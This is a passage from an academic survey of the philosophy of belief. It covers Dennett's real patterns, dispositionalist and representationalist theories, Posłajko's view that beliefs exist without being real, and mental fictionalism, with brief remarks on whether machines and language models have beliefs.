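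If Horowitz is right, the correspondence argument still shows that something real lies behind talk of beliefs. He considers his position a kind of realism for this reason. But it is not realism about beliefs in Fodor's sense, because a state that is about nothing cannot be true or false. Someone defending beliefs can concede that people are wrong about what their beliefs' contents are, but not that beliefs have no contents.

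### What would make the explanations true

A real state with a content might still not do what folk psychology says it does, because its content might make no difference to what it causes. Fred Dretske's example is a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but the glass would have broken whatever they meant. "She went because she believed that the shop sells bread" is a true explanation only if her belief caused her to go and the belief's content was relevant to its doing so.

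A well-known thought experiment gives a reason to doubt that the content of a belief is relevant to behaviour. Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition, although people there call it "water" and use it as we do. Oscar, on Earth, believes that water falls from clouds. His double on the other planet, Twoscar, has never come across water, so his belief is about the other liquid. Yet the two behave alike. It seems that content depends partly on things outside the head, but that only things inside the head can cause a person's movements.

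Lewis replies that Oscar and Twoscar also share a belief, that the stuff they have heard of under the name "water" falls from clouds. This shared content can help explain why they both look for an umbrella. Posłajko takes the difficulty more seriously and concludes that the causes of behaviour are inner states that are only parts of beliefs. Horowitz thinks the question is mostly one of terminology. One can equally say that the inner state is the belief and that outside facts help determine which belief it is. Donald Davidson made a similar point with sunburn. A burn is sunburn only if the sun caused it, but it is still a condition of the skin and still causes pain.

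That reply keeps beliefs as causes, but it doesn't show that their contents matter. Horowitz mentions an idea of Jackson and Pettit's that might. A property can be relevant to an effect without directly producing it, if its presence ensures that something is there to produce it. When boiling water cracks a flask, a few particular molecules break the glass. The water's temperature is still relevant, because at that temperature some molecules or other were almost certain to hit the glass hard enough. In the same way, certain neurons moved the woman's legs, but she would have gone to the same shop if she had stored the same belief in other neurons.

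The correspondence argument leaves out a further condition, which is that whatever is common to the states that could have been her belief has to make the difference to where she goes. The Mill Road case gives some evidence that it does, because changing what she hears changes where she walks, whichever neurons are involved. Nobody could have shown anything similar for demons. A priest might say that one demon wanted a man's soul and another wanted revenge, but the man's fits would not have varied with what the demon wanted.

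## Beliefs as patterns and dispositions

In the argument from physical states, the woman's belief about the shop is supposed to be somewhere in her brain. Other realists think she has the belief if what she does, says and thinks fits a certain pattern. Neuroscientists might explain how her brain produces that pattern without finding any one state that is the belief.

### Squares in the noise

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, starts with an example much simpler than a mind, a computer that prints frames of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the frame shows five black squares. The computer then gives 1, 10, 25, 33 or 50 per cent of the dots the wrong colour, depending on the frame. At 50 per cent, any dot is as likely to be wrong as right, and nobody can see the squares.

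Dennett tests whether the squares are really there in a noisy frame by asking how long a message must be to send the frame exactly. One can always send the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). One can also send the rule for the squares and list the dots that break it. The pattern is real if some such description is shorter than the full list. Dennett adapts this test from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who called a series random if it has no description much shorter than itself.

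We can estimate the lengths. If p is the share of dots that are wrong, an efficient code for saying which ones they are needs about

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)] bits

Suppose that stating the rule takes another 50 bits.

| Share of dots wrong | Bits for the exceptions | Bits for rule and exceptions | Saving on 900 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 123 | 777 |
| 10% | 422 | 472 | 428 |
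| 25% | 730 | 780 | 120 |
| 33% | 823 | 873 | 27 |
| 50% | 900 | 950 | None |

By this test the squares are real in every frame except the last, though only just in the frame with 33 per cent noise. They would be real even if nobody had noticed them. But people often don't need an exact copy. Someone who says "five black squares, with 25 per cent noise" has described a real pattern in very few words, even though drawing only the squares would give the wrong colour for a quarter of the dots.

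Dennett imagines two people betting on the next dot. Jones uses the simple rule on the frame with 33 per cent noise. Brown has found a further pattern in what Jones treats as noise. Brown is wrong only 5 per cent of the time, but has to work much harder. If they bet a pound at a time at even odds, Jones gains 34 pence a bet on average and Brown gains 90. But if Jones can place ten bets in the time Brown needs for one, Jones makes more money. When Brown calls Jones's pattern a mere appearance, Jones replies that betting on an illusion would not have made money.

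### The intentional stance

Dennett's next example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It has a grid of square cells, each on or off. A cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is at the next tick. A cell with exactly three is on at the next tick, and every other cell is off. Anyone patient enough can use this rule to predict every cell perfectly. But people who watch the grid soon notice the glider, a shape of five cells that travels diagonally, and can predict where it will be without working out each cell. These predictions are sometimes wrong, because stray cells can destroy a glider.

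In principle, one could build a computer out of gliders and other shapes and program it to play chess. Calculating its next move cell by cell would mean following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. Someone who knew how to read the grid could instead predict the move by asking what a good player would do in that position. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance, which means treating a thing as having beliefs and desires and expecting it to do what would be rational given them. People do this with one another all the time. They can easily predict that a man will duck if someone throws a brick at him, but trying to predict it by tracing the light from the brick into his eyes and the signals through his nerves would be hopeless.

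For Dennett, beliefs are real because describing people in terms of beliefs is much shorter than describing their neurons and still predicts a great deal. These descriptions are inexact, as "five black squares" is when it describes a noisy image, since people don't always do what their beliefs and desires suggest they will. Astrology also offers an elaborate system of patterns, but Dennett says that nobody has got rich by betting on them.

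He thinks Churchland may be right that neuroscientists will find a more accurate pattern than folk psychology. But that pattern, like Brown's, might take so much work to use that hardly anyone would give up the simpler one. Engineers still use Newton's mechanics for most purposes, although Einstein's is more accurate.

Dennett's test doesn't show that beliefs exist as objects that lie behind people's behaviour and produce it. Astronomers who believed in crystal spheres also had a short description that predicted well, but the spheres didn't exist. But Dennett compares beliefs with centres of gravity, which aren't physical parts of objects. The centre of gravity of a ring is in the empty space in the middle, yet it helps predict how the ring will balance. The comparison makes it much harder for neuroscientists to show that beliefs don't exist, though it also makes beliefs less substantial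 than the inner states that Fodor wanted.

Fodor thinks that folk psychology could work so well only if the brain contained the pattern in a pure form, with errors added later, just as the computer printed perfect squares and then spoiled some dots. Dennett responds with a second set of frames that look much the same. This time the program scatters black dots at random, most densely around five places along each row. It then repeatedly picks three dots, one above another, and gives all three the colour that most of them have. Squares with fairly sharp edges gradually appear, although the program has no rule for drawing squares. Dennett suspects that something similar makes people's beliefs look sharper than the states behind them, since people have to describe those states in separate words. The example shows that Fodor's explanation isn't the only possible one, but not which explanation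 is true of brains.

### Two interpretations of Ella

You can usually divide the same data into pattern and noise in many ways, so several patterns may pass Dennett's test at once, as he accepts. Suppose Brown and Jones each interpret what a woman called Ella believes and wants. They mostly agree, and both predict her behaviour well. When they disagree, sometimes one is right and sometimes the other, and neither can find a way to improve. Dennett thinks there might then be no fact about which interpretation gives her real beliefs.

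Brown and Jones may even disagree about whether Ella will kill herself. If she does, as Brown predicted, Dennett says that doesn't prove Brown understood her better, because Brown was wrong on other occasions, such as when she ordered lobster instead of steak. Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Dennett thinks this is too reassuring, since his two interpreters expect different things to happen.

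Dennett shows only that this could happen. In ordinary life, when two people disagree about a friend, one often has to invent more and more far-fetched explanations for her behaviour, and Dennett agrees that this can show an interpretation to be wrong. His conclusion is also hard to accept in the serious case. If Ella had been silently telling herself for weeks that she wanted to die, Jones would surely have been mistaken about her, even if he had predicted her dinners accurately.

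### Joe's beer and Geraldine's son

Eric Schwitzgebel's account of belief includes what people silently tell themselves. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), he holds that believing something is nothing more than having, at least roughly, the right dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to do or undergo something in certain circumstances, as salt tends to dissolve in water. Each belief has a "dispositional stereotype", the cluster of dispositions that people associate with it.

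Schwitzgebel's standard example is Joe's belief that there is beer in the fridge. If Joe believes this, he will tend to say so when asked, go to the fridge when he wants a beer, feel surprised if he finds none there, and conclude that there is beer in the house. Earlier philosophers who explained belief by dispositions mostly tried to do so in terms of outward behaviour. Galen Strawson objected to this approach by imagining creatures who have beliefs and desires about the weather but cannot act on them. Schwitzgebel can allow that such creatures have beliefs, because they still think and feel as believers do.

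Joe might not show these dispositions even if he has the belief. He may be too stingy to admit that he has beer, or know that speaking would set off a bomb. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could list all such exceptions, but thinks the same is true of many useful generalisations. For example, traffic in Los Angeles slows down at five o'clock, but not on a holiday or when a freak snowstorm has closed the roads.

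Geraldine is a harder case. Her teenage son Adam smokes marijuana. She usually denies this sincerely, and over lunch she criticises a friend whose daughter uses drugs. But she is afraid when Adam comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and she sees through his denials. In some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes. She feels confident at one time that he smokes and at another that he doesn't, which is different from just being unsure, as she might be about the result of an election.

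Schwitzgebel thinks that neither "she believes it" nor "she doesn't" is quite accurate. The better answer depends on why someone is asking. If her husband wants to know whether finding drugs in Adam's room would astonish her, the better answer might be that she already believes it. If he wants to know whether she will back him up when he confronts Adam, the better answer is that she doesn't. Her state of mind is the same in both cases. Schwitzgebel says that once someone has described all her dispositions, there is no further question about what she really believes.

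### Experiments on inner representations

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, argue that Schwitzgebel's theory doesn't explain why Geraldine is harsh with her friend at lunch, although her harshness seems natural in his story. They are representationalists, who hold that to believe something is to have a stored inner representation with that content. Like Fodor, they think these representations are structured like sentences. On their account, Geraldine has stored two contradictory beliefs in separate fragments of memory. Talk of teenagers and drugs brings both to mind, the conflict is unpleasant, and she relieves it by being hard on her friend.

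This explanation comes from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people do a boring task, turning knobs, and then offered them either 1 dollar or 20 dollars to tell the next person that it had been fun. Those paid 1 dollar later said they had enjoyed the task more than those paid 20 dollars did. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's reading, 20 dollars was a good enough reason to lie, but the people paid 1 dollar believed both that they were good people and that they had lied for almost nothing. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think they escaped this conflict by coming to believe that the task had been fun.

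Another experiment is about the form of beliefs. In 1956 Jerome Bruner and colleagues reported that people told to pick out the spades and clubs from a pack of cards were faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to pick out the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, although both groups were looking for the same cards. Representationalists can say that the slower group's belief about the task contained extra parts, corresponding to "not". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think a dispositionalist can say only that this group was disposed to be slow.

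In a 2012 study by Carlo Reverberi and colleagues, people read a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". A "3" flashed too briefly for them to notice then made them quicker to respond to an "8", but a flashed "8" did not make them quicker to respond to a "3". This suggests that they drew the conclusion automatically and that the direction of the "if" mattered.

These experiments are good evidence that some mental states have parts and that the parts affect how people think. They are weaker evidence about long-held beliefs. The people in Reverberi's study had just read the sentence, and the card sorters could have been repeating their instructions to themselves. Festinger and Carlsmith's result suggests that a conflict changed people's opinions, but a conflict between states unlike sentences might also have changed them.

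Dispositionalists can also accept that inner representations explain why people have the dispositions they do. Schwitzgebel (2022) explains in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* that representationalists commit themselves to a particular kind of mental storage, while dispositionalists hold that beliefs guide behaviour and leave open how beliefs are stored. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that if representations explain what beliefs do, scientists should conclude that beliefs are representations. So the dispute is partly about whether "belief" refers to a role or to whatever fills that role.

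### How many beliefs about the beer

*Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (Schwitzgebel 2023), a chapter for the Oxford collection *The Nature of Belief* (2026), argues against the strong version of representationalism that Schwitzgebel finds in Fodor and Mandelbaum. On this view, believing something normally requires a stored representation with exactly that content, which is either present or absent, and people act when particular stored beliefs and desires combine.

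In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2025) asks how many representations this would take. His example is Cynthia, who knows that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager, a cheap beer, in the door of her fridge. She presumably also believes that there are fewer than 100 bottles in the fridge, fewer than 101, and so on without end. Apart from these beliefs about numbers, she believes that there is beer in the kitchen, that there is cheap beer in the usual place, and much else. If her beliefs can vary in nine respects, such as brand, price and place, with ten possibilities for each, she has a billion (10⁹) of them. Storing even 1 per cent would take ten million representations for one small fact about a fridge.

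The usual reply is that Cynthia stores a few "core" beliefs and can quickly derive the others, which are tacit. Schwitzgebel objects that almost none of her beliefs would then be stored in the supposedly normal way. The reply may also credit people with too many beliefs. Anyone who knows that a number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, but most people don't believe this until they work it out. Worse, in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so anyone with two conflicting beliefs might tacitly believe everything.

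Representationalists could answer the last two points by counting only conclusions that a person would accept at once, without reasoning. But whether she would do so is a fact about her dispositions, so this answer brings the two views closer together.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think experiments could show which beliefs people have stored. Deriving something usually takes longer than remembering it, so someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets should agree with that faster than with the claim that there are fewer than 127. They admit that speed is an imperfect guide, since remembering an old password may take longer than judging that the universe has more atoms than there have been presidents called Bush. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could separate these differences in speed from the time it takes to understand the question. His doubt seems right in Cynthia's case,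 since it is hard to see how timing would show whether she had stored "beer" or "Lucky Lager".

Schwitzgebel raises a similar problem about causes. If a single stored belief sent Cynthia to the fridge, there should be a fact about whether it was the one about beer or the one about Lucky Lager in the door. He thinks there is no such fact, just as no single sentence gives the exact cause of the First World War. These arguments are quite strong against the idea that each belief is stored as its own sentence, but weaker against the idea that Cynthia has some stored information about her fridge, perhaps more like a map, that explains all these beliefs together.

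### Whether dispositions cause anything

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's main objection to dispositionalism is that it can't explain how beliefs cause behaviour. A fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it. Similarly, the woman's disposition to go to the shop does nothing until some event in her mind sets it off, and they think this event must involve a representation. A dispositionalist could say that the real cause is whatever underlies the disposition, as the bonds between molecules underlie the fragility of glass. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that if this is a neural state, it probably varies so much between people that beliefs could not have predictable effects. If it is a psychological state, it is presumably a representation.

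The point about neural states isn't very convincing, because things with little in common physically can behave alike. Wine glasses, icicles and dry biscuits all break predictably when dropped. McKitrick (2005), in *Are dispositions causally relevant?*, argues that dispositions are causally relevant on the most plausible accounts of causal relevance. Dennett makes a similar claim about patterns. A restaurant sign that says "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more people in New York will come to believe that lunch is free. Changing the colour of the letters matters much less than changing what passers-by take them to mean. Dennett thinks that anyone who finds a pattern like this has found a real cause, though not one like those in physics.

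This is a good reason to think that dispositions do more than summarise behaviour. But dispositionalists still struggle to explain how someone can act on one belief and not another. Inspector Clouseau has all the dispositions that go with his belief about the train and his belief about the hotel, whichever of the two he relied on. Schwitzgebel might say that there is sometimes no fact about which belief someone acted on, as with Cynthia's beer. That is harder to accept in the case of the man who took an umbrella, because it would mean there is no fact about whether he stole it or took it by mistake.

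### A machine that looks up its answers

If having beliefs is only a matter of fitting a pattern, even an unintelligent machine might have them. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of that length. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that matches the exchange so far and types the next line, without working anything out. Block concluded that whether something is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour.

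Nobody could build this machine. If a person could make any of 1,000 sensible remarks at each of 30 turns, the list would need 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. So anything we meet that talks this well must work in some other way, and we are unlikely to go wrong by taking the intentional stance toward it. But we can still ask whether the machine would have beliefs if it existed.

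The machine's conversation contains a real pattern by Dennett's test, because "It thinks the shop sells bread" would be a short and useful description of what it types. If the beliefs belong instead to the programmers who chose the replies, as the remote-controlled robot's apparent beliefs belong to the Martians, then belief depends on where the pattern came from as well as on the pattern. Schwitzgebel has a simpler answer. The machine can only type, and if it has no experiences, it is never disposed to feel surprised or to think silently about bread, so it has only a small part of the stereotype. This answer depends on including thoughts and feelings in the stereotype. A theory that counts only outward behaviour would imply that the machine has beliefs.

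The example also gives some support to representationalists, since the machine lacks representations that combine to produce new conclusions. According to Mandelbaum and Ballarini, philosophers used to think that thermostats and chess computers have beliefs only if dispositionalism is true, but large language models may count as believers on a wider range of theories if their inner representations are complex enough.

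### Beliefs that depend on interpreters

Interpretivists hold that to believe something is to be correctly interpretable as believing it. Krzysztof Posłajko, who holds that beliefs exist but are not real, objects to this view. If what a person believes depends on what her neighbours judge that she believes, it is hard to see how they could ever be wrong. If it depends on something else that makes their judgements correct, interpretation seems to play no part in determining what she believes.

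In *Studia Semiotyczne*, Bruno Mölder answers that what matters is a "canonical" ascription, roughly the one that the proper standards for ascribing beliefs would support, rather than what any actual interpreter thinks. Similarly, there would be no goals in football without people who follow the rules of the game, but a referee can still be wrong about whether a team has scored. This shows how interpreters could make mistakes, though someone would still have to say what the standards are without assuming that there are already beliefs to get right.

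Devin Curry, another interpretivist, thinks that beliefs are a natural kind whose nature depends partly on people's practice of interpreting one another. Many kinds, in science as well as everyday life, depend on social conditions. Money does, for example, and people don't consider it unreal for that reason. Tad Zawidzki suggests that belief as Dennett conceives of it could be a natural kind because natural selection keeps its typical features together.

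Brice Bantegnie defends dispositionalism in the same issue and claims that dispositions can be natural kinds too. Chemistry offers some support for this. On one standard definition, an acid is a substance that tends to give up hydrogen ions, and chemists can predict a great deal from knowing that something is an acid, even though acids differ in composition. Whether belief is as useful a category depends on how much we can predict from it, which is the question Dennett began with.

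### Whole persons and parts of brains

All these views make it easier to see how folk psychology could survive if neuroscientists stopped using its categories. Neuroscientists have taken many of their categories, such as memory and attention, from everyday talk. Dewhurst's *Folk psychological and neurocognitive ontologies* describes how badly such categories can fit the brain. One region on the underside of the left half of the brain is active when people read words, sort pictures of animals, and handle visual or tactile information more generally. In 2005 Cathy Price and Karl Friston proposed a single new function for it, "sensorimotor integration", that would cover all of these. Critics replied that this was too broad to explain anything, and that a region's function may depend on the task.

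If folk psychology were a theory about parts of the brain, findings like these might be a reason to give it up. Dewhurst thinks Fodor and the Churchlands were both wrong to read it that way. He argues that people use folk psychology to interpret, predict and explain what whole persons do, by ascribing dispositional states to them. On this view, a driver can be cautious even if no part of their brain specialises in caution. Neuroscientists can therefore replace their categories without competing with the neighbour who says the woman thinks the shop sells bread.

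This is a plausible account of much everyday talk, and it answers anyone who argues that there are no beliefs simply because they match brain regions poorly. But Egan's example of the remote-controlled robot suggests that people also care about some facts inside the head. Dewhurst's proposal also doesn't protect folk psychology from psychological evidence, since psychologists study whole persons too. Evidence that people misreport their reasons, or say one thing and do another, counts as much against a description of whole persons as against a theory of the brain.

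## Speaking of beliefs without full realism

Most dispositionalists and interpretivists think that beliefs are real, even if they are not separate items stored in the head. Krzysztof Posłajko agrees with much of their account but concludes that beliefs exist without being real. Mental fictionalists go further and doubt or deny that beliefs exist, but think people should keep talking about them. Posłajko and the fictionalists can both say "She thinks the shop sells bread", but they disagree about whether the sentence is literally true.

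### Existing without being real

Posłajko's book *Unreal Beliefs* (2024), which gave the special issue of *Studia Semiotyczne* its title, starts from an undemanding idea of existence, on which chairs exist if some things meet the ordinary standards for being a chair. The woman says that the shop sells bread, goes there when she wants some and sends visitors there. By ordinary standards she believes that the shop sells bread, so at least one belief exists. Unlike eliminativists, Posłajko can therefore say without contradiction that he believes his own theory.

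To be real in Posłajko's sense, something has to do more than exist. He takes from David Lewis a distinction between natural properties, which mark real divisions in nature, and all the others. For Lewis, any collection of things corresponds to a property, even the collection of all teaspoons and admirals. Naturalness comes in degrees, with the properties of basic physics at one end, teaspoons-and-admirals at the other, and money somewhere between. Posłajko asks three questions to find out where belief belongs:

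1. Do people who share a belief resemble each other in some objective way, and do beliefs in general have much in common?
2. Do beliefs help to cause what people do?
3. Can anyone explain, in more basic terms, how beliefs have content?

Posłajko answers no to all three, at least on present evidence. The scholar and the distracted student who both believe that Kennedy went to Harvard may have little else in common. He accepts that inner states cause people's actions, but he doubts that these states match the beliefs people ordinarily attribute to one another. He also thinks that every attempt to explain content in natural terms has faced serious problems.

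Posłajko illustrates the first question with valves and predators. Both are defined by what they do, but valves have little else in common, whereas predators seem to share many features besides hunting. Muhammad Ali Khalidi counts a category as a natural kind if there are surprising generalisations about its members that go beyond the definition. Richard Boyd also requires a mechanism that keeps the shared features together, as natural selection does for a species. Posłajko thinks that the people who share a given belief are more like valves than predators. He also doubts that beliefs in general form a natural kind, partly because psychologists use the word "belief" for several kinds of state and don't agree on how to detect them. He compares beliefs in general to heads of state, who exist but range from ceremonial presidents to dictators and have nothing very interesting in common.

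So when Posłajko says that beliefs are not real, he means partly that "belief" is a poor scientific category and partly that beliefs are not as they seem, because he thinks ordinary people take them to be stored inner causes. He doesn't claim to have proved this, but he argues that realists make the bolder claim and haven't yet produced the evidence for it. That argument is reasonable for the first two questions, but less so for the third. In 1910 biologists could not say what genes were made of, and that was no reason to think that genes weren't real.

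### Money, detectives and the cold sea

Tadeusz Zawidzki argues in *Locating Belief on the Spectrum of Existence* (2025) that Posłajko's tests are less damaging to belief than they look. Economists have to mention what people want and think to explain why a banknote is worth ten pounds, so money does no better than belief on the third question. Yet Zawidzki counts money as a natural kind because it supports surprising economic predictions.

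He thinks belief also supports surprising predictions. A detective who tricks a suspect into giving himself away has to keep track of what the suspect thinks the police know. Even if psychologists found no use for the word "belief" in their theories, detectives could still use it successfully.

Zawidzki also thinks that the mechanism Boyd requires, which keeps the features of belief together, need not be in the brain. Besides natural selection, he proposes a social mechanism, based on Robert Brandom's idea that to say something is to take on a commitment. If someone says that Cleveland is north of Columbus, others expect her to agree that Columbus is south of Cleveland, and correct her if she doesn't. Such corrections make people more predictable. They also explain one way in which beliefs differ from ordinary causes. If a man says he believes that a team will lose and then bets on it to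 win, his friends don't have to conclude that he never believed it, because they can ask him to explain himself or change his bet. A doctor who suspects a viral infection can't resolve a negative test in this way.

Posłajko replies in *Studia Semiotyczne* that being a believer is a social role from which little follows. In an example he borrows from Crispin Wright, someone who believes that the sea is cold may stay out of it, or plunge in because he likes cold water. People have odd desires, weak wills and unusual background assumptions, so almost any behaviour can fit almost any belief. Posłajko suspects that people predict one another mostly by processes that don't involve attributing beliefs.

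But a belief could be important for prediction even if it predicts nothing by itself. Mass is important in physics, although knowing a stone's mass doesn't tell us how it will move unless we also know the forces on it. The friend who sent the woman to Mill Road changed what she did by changing one thing she thought, while her wants and habits stayed the same. Posłajko's point is stronger if he means that there is no complete list of the things that can combine with a belief, whereas a physicist can usually list the forces on a stone. This would make predictions from beliefs less exact but not worthless.

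### Whether rules of reasoning can change behaviour

Piotr Kozak defends a more thorough realism in the same issue of *Studia Semiotyczne*. He starts from the fact that people can learn to reason better. Suppose a student learns modus tollens, the rule that if p implies q, and q is false, then p is false. She thinks that a lamp would be on if the shop were open, and she sees that the lamp is off. She applies the rule, concludes that the shop is shut and goes home. Kozak argues that the rule could affect her only if she had some attitude towards it that helped to cause her conclusion. That attitude would also need to keep the same content from one day to the next, or nobody could say whether she was still following the rule. So if rules of reasoning can change behaviour, beliefs are causes with stable contents, and they are real in Posłajko's sense.

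Kozak models his argument on a well-known argument that numbers exist because our best scientific theories can't do without them. He claims that our best theories of reasoning can't do without beliefs.

Posłajko accepts that if rules of reasoning change behaviour in this way, beliefs are causes, so he denies that the rules do this. A rule can be in force without anyone having decided to follow it. People judge one another's English by its rules, though few native speakers ever decided to follow them. In his view, people pick up ways of reasoning without intending to, others criticise their reasoning, and further processes that they don't control lead them to reason better. He adds that it may be impossible to adopt a basic rule of logic by deciding to, since applying the decision would require some logic. He admits that his view may have serious drawbacks.

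His account is plausible for native languages and perhaps for the most basic logic, but much less so for rules that people learn late and explicitly. A doctor may read that a positive test for a rare disease is often a false alarm, and the next day tell a patient not to worry yet. It is hard to explain the change without saying that she took in what she read. This is good evidence of an inner state with content that affects what she does. It doesn't show that the state is separate from her other beliefs, and Kozak allows that a dispositionalist could accept his conclusion.

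If no hidden essence determines which things have beliefs, people have some freedom to decide how far to extend the word, including whether to apply it to machines. Schwitzgebel, who thinks that belief normally involves experiences such as feeling surprised, introduces the term "belief*" in *Studia Semiotyczne* for a state that produces the right behaviour and inferences, with or without experience. A robot nurse believes* that a patient's pills are in the second drawer if it goes there to get them, tells people that they are there, and starts a search when someone has moved them. A language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so, draws the obvious conclusions and rarely contradicts itself. In March 2025 Schwitzgebel found models too inconsistent about the periodic table to have beliefs* about some of it, though newer models are much more reliable.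 He expects that people will eventually drop the asterisk and just say "belief". Posłajko thinks that a robot would also need motives and plans of its own to count as a believer, which a chatbot that can steer a vacuum cleaner lacks. He adds that people should ask whether calling robots believers would serve their moral and social aims.

### Folk psychology as a story

In *Mental Fictionalism*, Wallace proposes a way for people who find the arguments for eliminativism persuasive, but can't imagine giving up the word "belief", to keep using it. Someone who says that Superman wears blue tights isn't committed to Superman's existence, because the sentence is short for "In the Superman stories, Superman wears blue tights". Wallace suggests treating folk psychology as a story too. "She believes that the shop sells bread" then means "According to folk psychology, she believes that the shop sells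 bread", which can be true even if there are no beliefs.

One difficulty is that no book contains the story. Parent (2024), in *Ontology After Folk Psychology; or, Why Eliminativists Should Be Mental Fictionalists*, proposes writing one. Let F be a list of sentences that includes the generalisations of folk psychology, along with ordinary facts about particular people. F might say that someone who reads a shop's sign usually believes what it says, and that the woman has read the sign. Write F ⊢ "p" to mean that a computer could derive the sentence "p" from the list by formal rules. Parent's first proposal is then:

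"p" is true if and only if F ⊢ "p"

The rule leads the eliminativist to contradict herself. "Beliefs exist" follows from F, so by the rule it is true, and therefore beliefs exist. To avoid this, Parent applies the rule only where people can't easily do without folk psychology, as when they predict what a neighbour will do. Elsewhere, including in philosophical arguments, "Beliefs exist" has its ordinary meaning, and the eliminativist can deny it.

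Fictionalists treat folk psychology as a story, and like most stories it will leave some questions open. The folklore about Santa Claus doesn't settle whether he has a mole on his back, and folk psychology may not settle whether a smoker really wants to give up but can't, or could give up but doesn't really want to. Parent thinks the fictionalist can either add to the story or accept that the question has no answer.

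Adam Toon's version of fictionalism uses Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. In one of Walton's examples, children pretend that the bicycles in a garage are horses in a corral. Each bicycle counts as one horse, so a child who hasn't noticed a bicycle can be wrong about how many horses there are. Talk of beliefs might work similarly, with a person's words and actions determining what they believe in the game. This would explain how people can be wrong about someone's beliefs even though the beliefs are fictional.

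Any fictionalist also has to explain why mentioning beliefs seems to explain what people do. Wallace points out that events in a story can have real effects, as when a man laughs because Superman got his cape caught in the door of a phone booth. But he laughs because he has read or seen the story, whereas the woman would have walked to the shop even if nobody had ever told a story about beliefs. So something in her must explain the walk, and the better it matches what the story says about her belief, the less reason there is to call the belief fictional.

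### Whether anyone is pretending

One objection is that people who talk about beliefs don't seem to be telling a story. If someone points out that Superman isn't among the people who wear blue tights, we immediately say we were only talking about the comics. Nobody says anything similar on hearing that neuroscientists have found no beliefs. Wallace replies that not all talk of this kind feels like fiction. People say the sun sets at 7.52 without feeling that they are speaking loosely, although it is the earth that moves.

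Joyce, in *Psychological fictionalism, and the threat of fictionalist suicide*, adds that people can engage in make-believe without noticing it. He suggests that someone may be doing so if they say a thing in daily life but would deny it when asked seriously enough. This test is helpful, but most talk of beliefs doesn't seem to count as make-believe under it. Anyone who knows some astronomy will admit that the sun doesn't really go down, but if a friend seriously asked whether the woman really thinks that the shop sells bread, most of us would say that she does.

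Joyce also distinguishes fictionalists who claim to describe how people already talk from those who recommend talking differently. The objection is strong against the first group but doesn't affect the second, which includes Parent. However, the second group has more trouble with a different objection. Lycan argues that it is more certain that Granny wants a beer than that the premises of any argument for eliminativism are true. Wallace suggests that Lycan is certain only that Granny wants a beer according to folk psychology, and has overlooked the difference between this and her actually wanting one. That reply works only if people already talk about beliefs and desires as part of a fiction. If they don't, Lycan's certainty is about what Granny actually wants, and the fictionalist has to show that it is misplaced.

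Pretending also seems to require a mind. The children treat the bicycles as horses while knowing that they are bicycles, and if nobody knows or believes anything, it is hard to see how they differ from children who have made a mistake. Wallace replies that something different happens in the brain when people play and when they are in earnest, even if words like "pretend" don't describe it accurately. Eliminativists give the same answer when critics accuse them of refuting themselves.

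This objection is more serious for Toon's version than for Parent's. Parent's version requires no pretending, just as "According to folklore, Santa Claus wears a red suit" is a plain statement. Parent also avoids relying on what the story's sentences mean, because a computer can derive one string of symbols from another without understanding either. But Parent has to explain why these strings help people to find one another at the shop. The obvious answer, which a realist would also give, is that the sentences describe something about people fairly well.

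### What each sense of "illusion" would change

If beliefs and desires are illusions, people may have to change how they assign legal guilt, explain historical events and decide what is good for someone. How much would have to change depends on what "illusion" means.

| What the speaker may mean | Legal intent | Explanations of past events | Getting what one wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are no beliefs or desires | Nobody has ever intended a crime | Nothing ever happened because of what someone thought or wanted | Nobody has any desires to satisfy |
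| They are not as they seem | People intend crimes, but there may be no fact about which of two motives moved them | Some explanations by motive are true, but less exact than they sound | People have desires, perhaps vaguer ones than they suppose |
| They are poor scientific categories | Courts can keep their own categories | Historians can keep theirs | Desires still count, but perhaps not all in the same way |
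| Talk of them is a useful fiction | People intend crimes according to folk psychology | People acted from motives according to folk psychology | People have desires according to folk psychology |
| People often misreport them | A defendant's account of his motive is weak evidence | So are memoirs | What people say they want is a fallible guide to their good |

### Intent

A man who takes someone else's umbrella is a thief if he meant to steal it, but not if he thought it was his own. If there are no beliefs, the difference can't be what he believed. Courts could ignore what went on in his head, as they often do for speeding, but would then punish people for honest mistakes. Or they could ask what he would have done on learning whose umbrella it was. An eliminativist can distinguish a man who would have returned it from one who would have hidden it, and needn't mention beliefs to do so. But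 this test would separate thieves from absent-minded people in much the same way as the current legal test, and a dispositionalist would say that it detects intentions.

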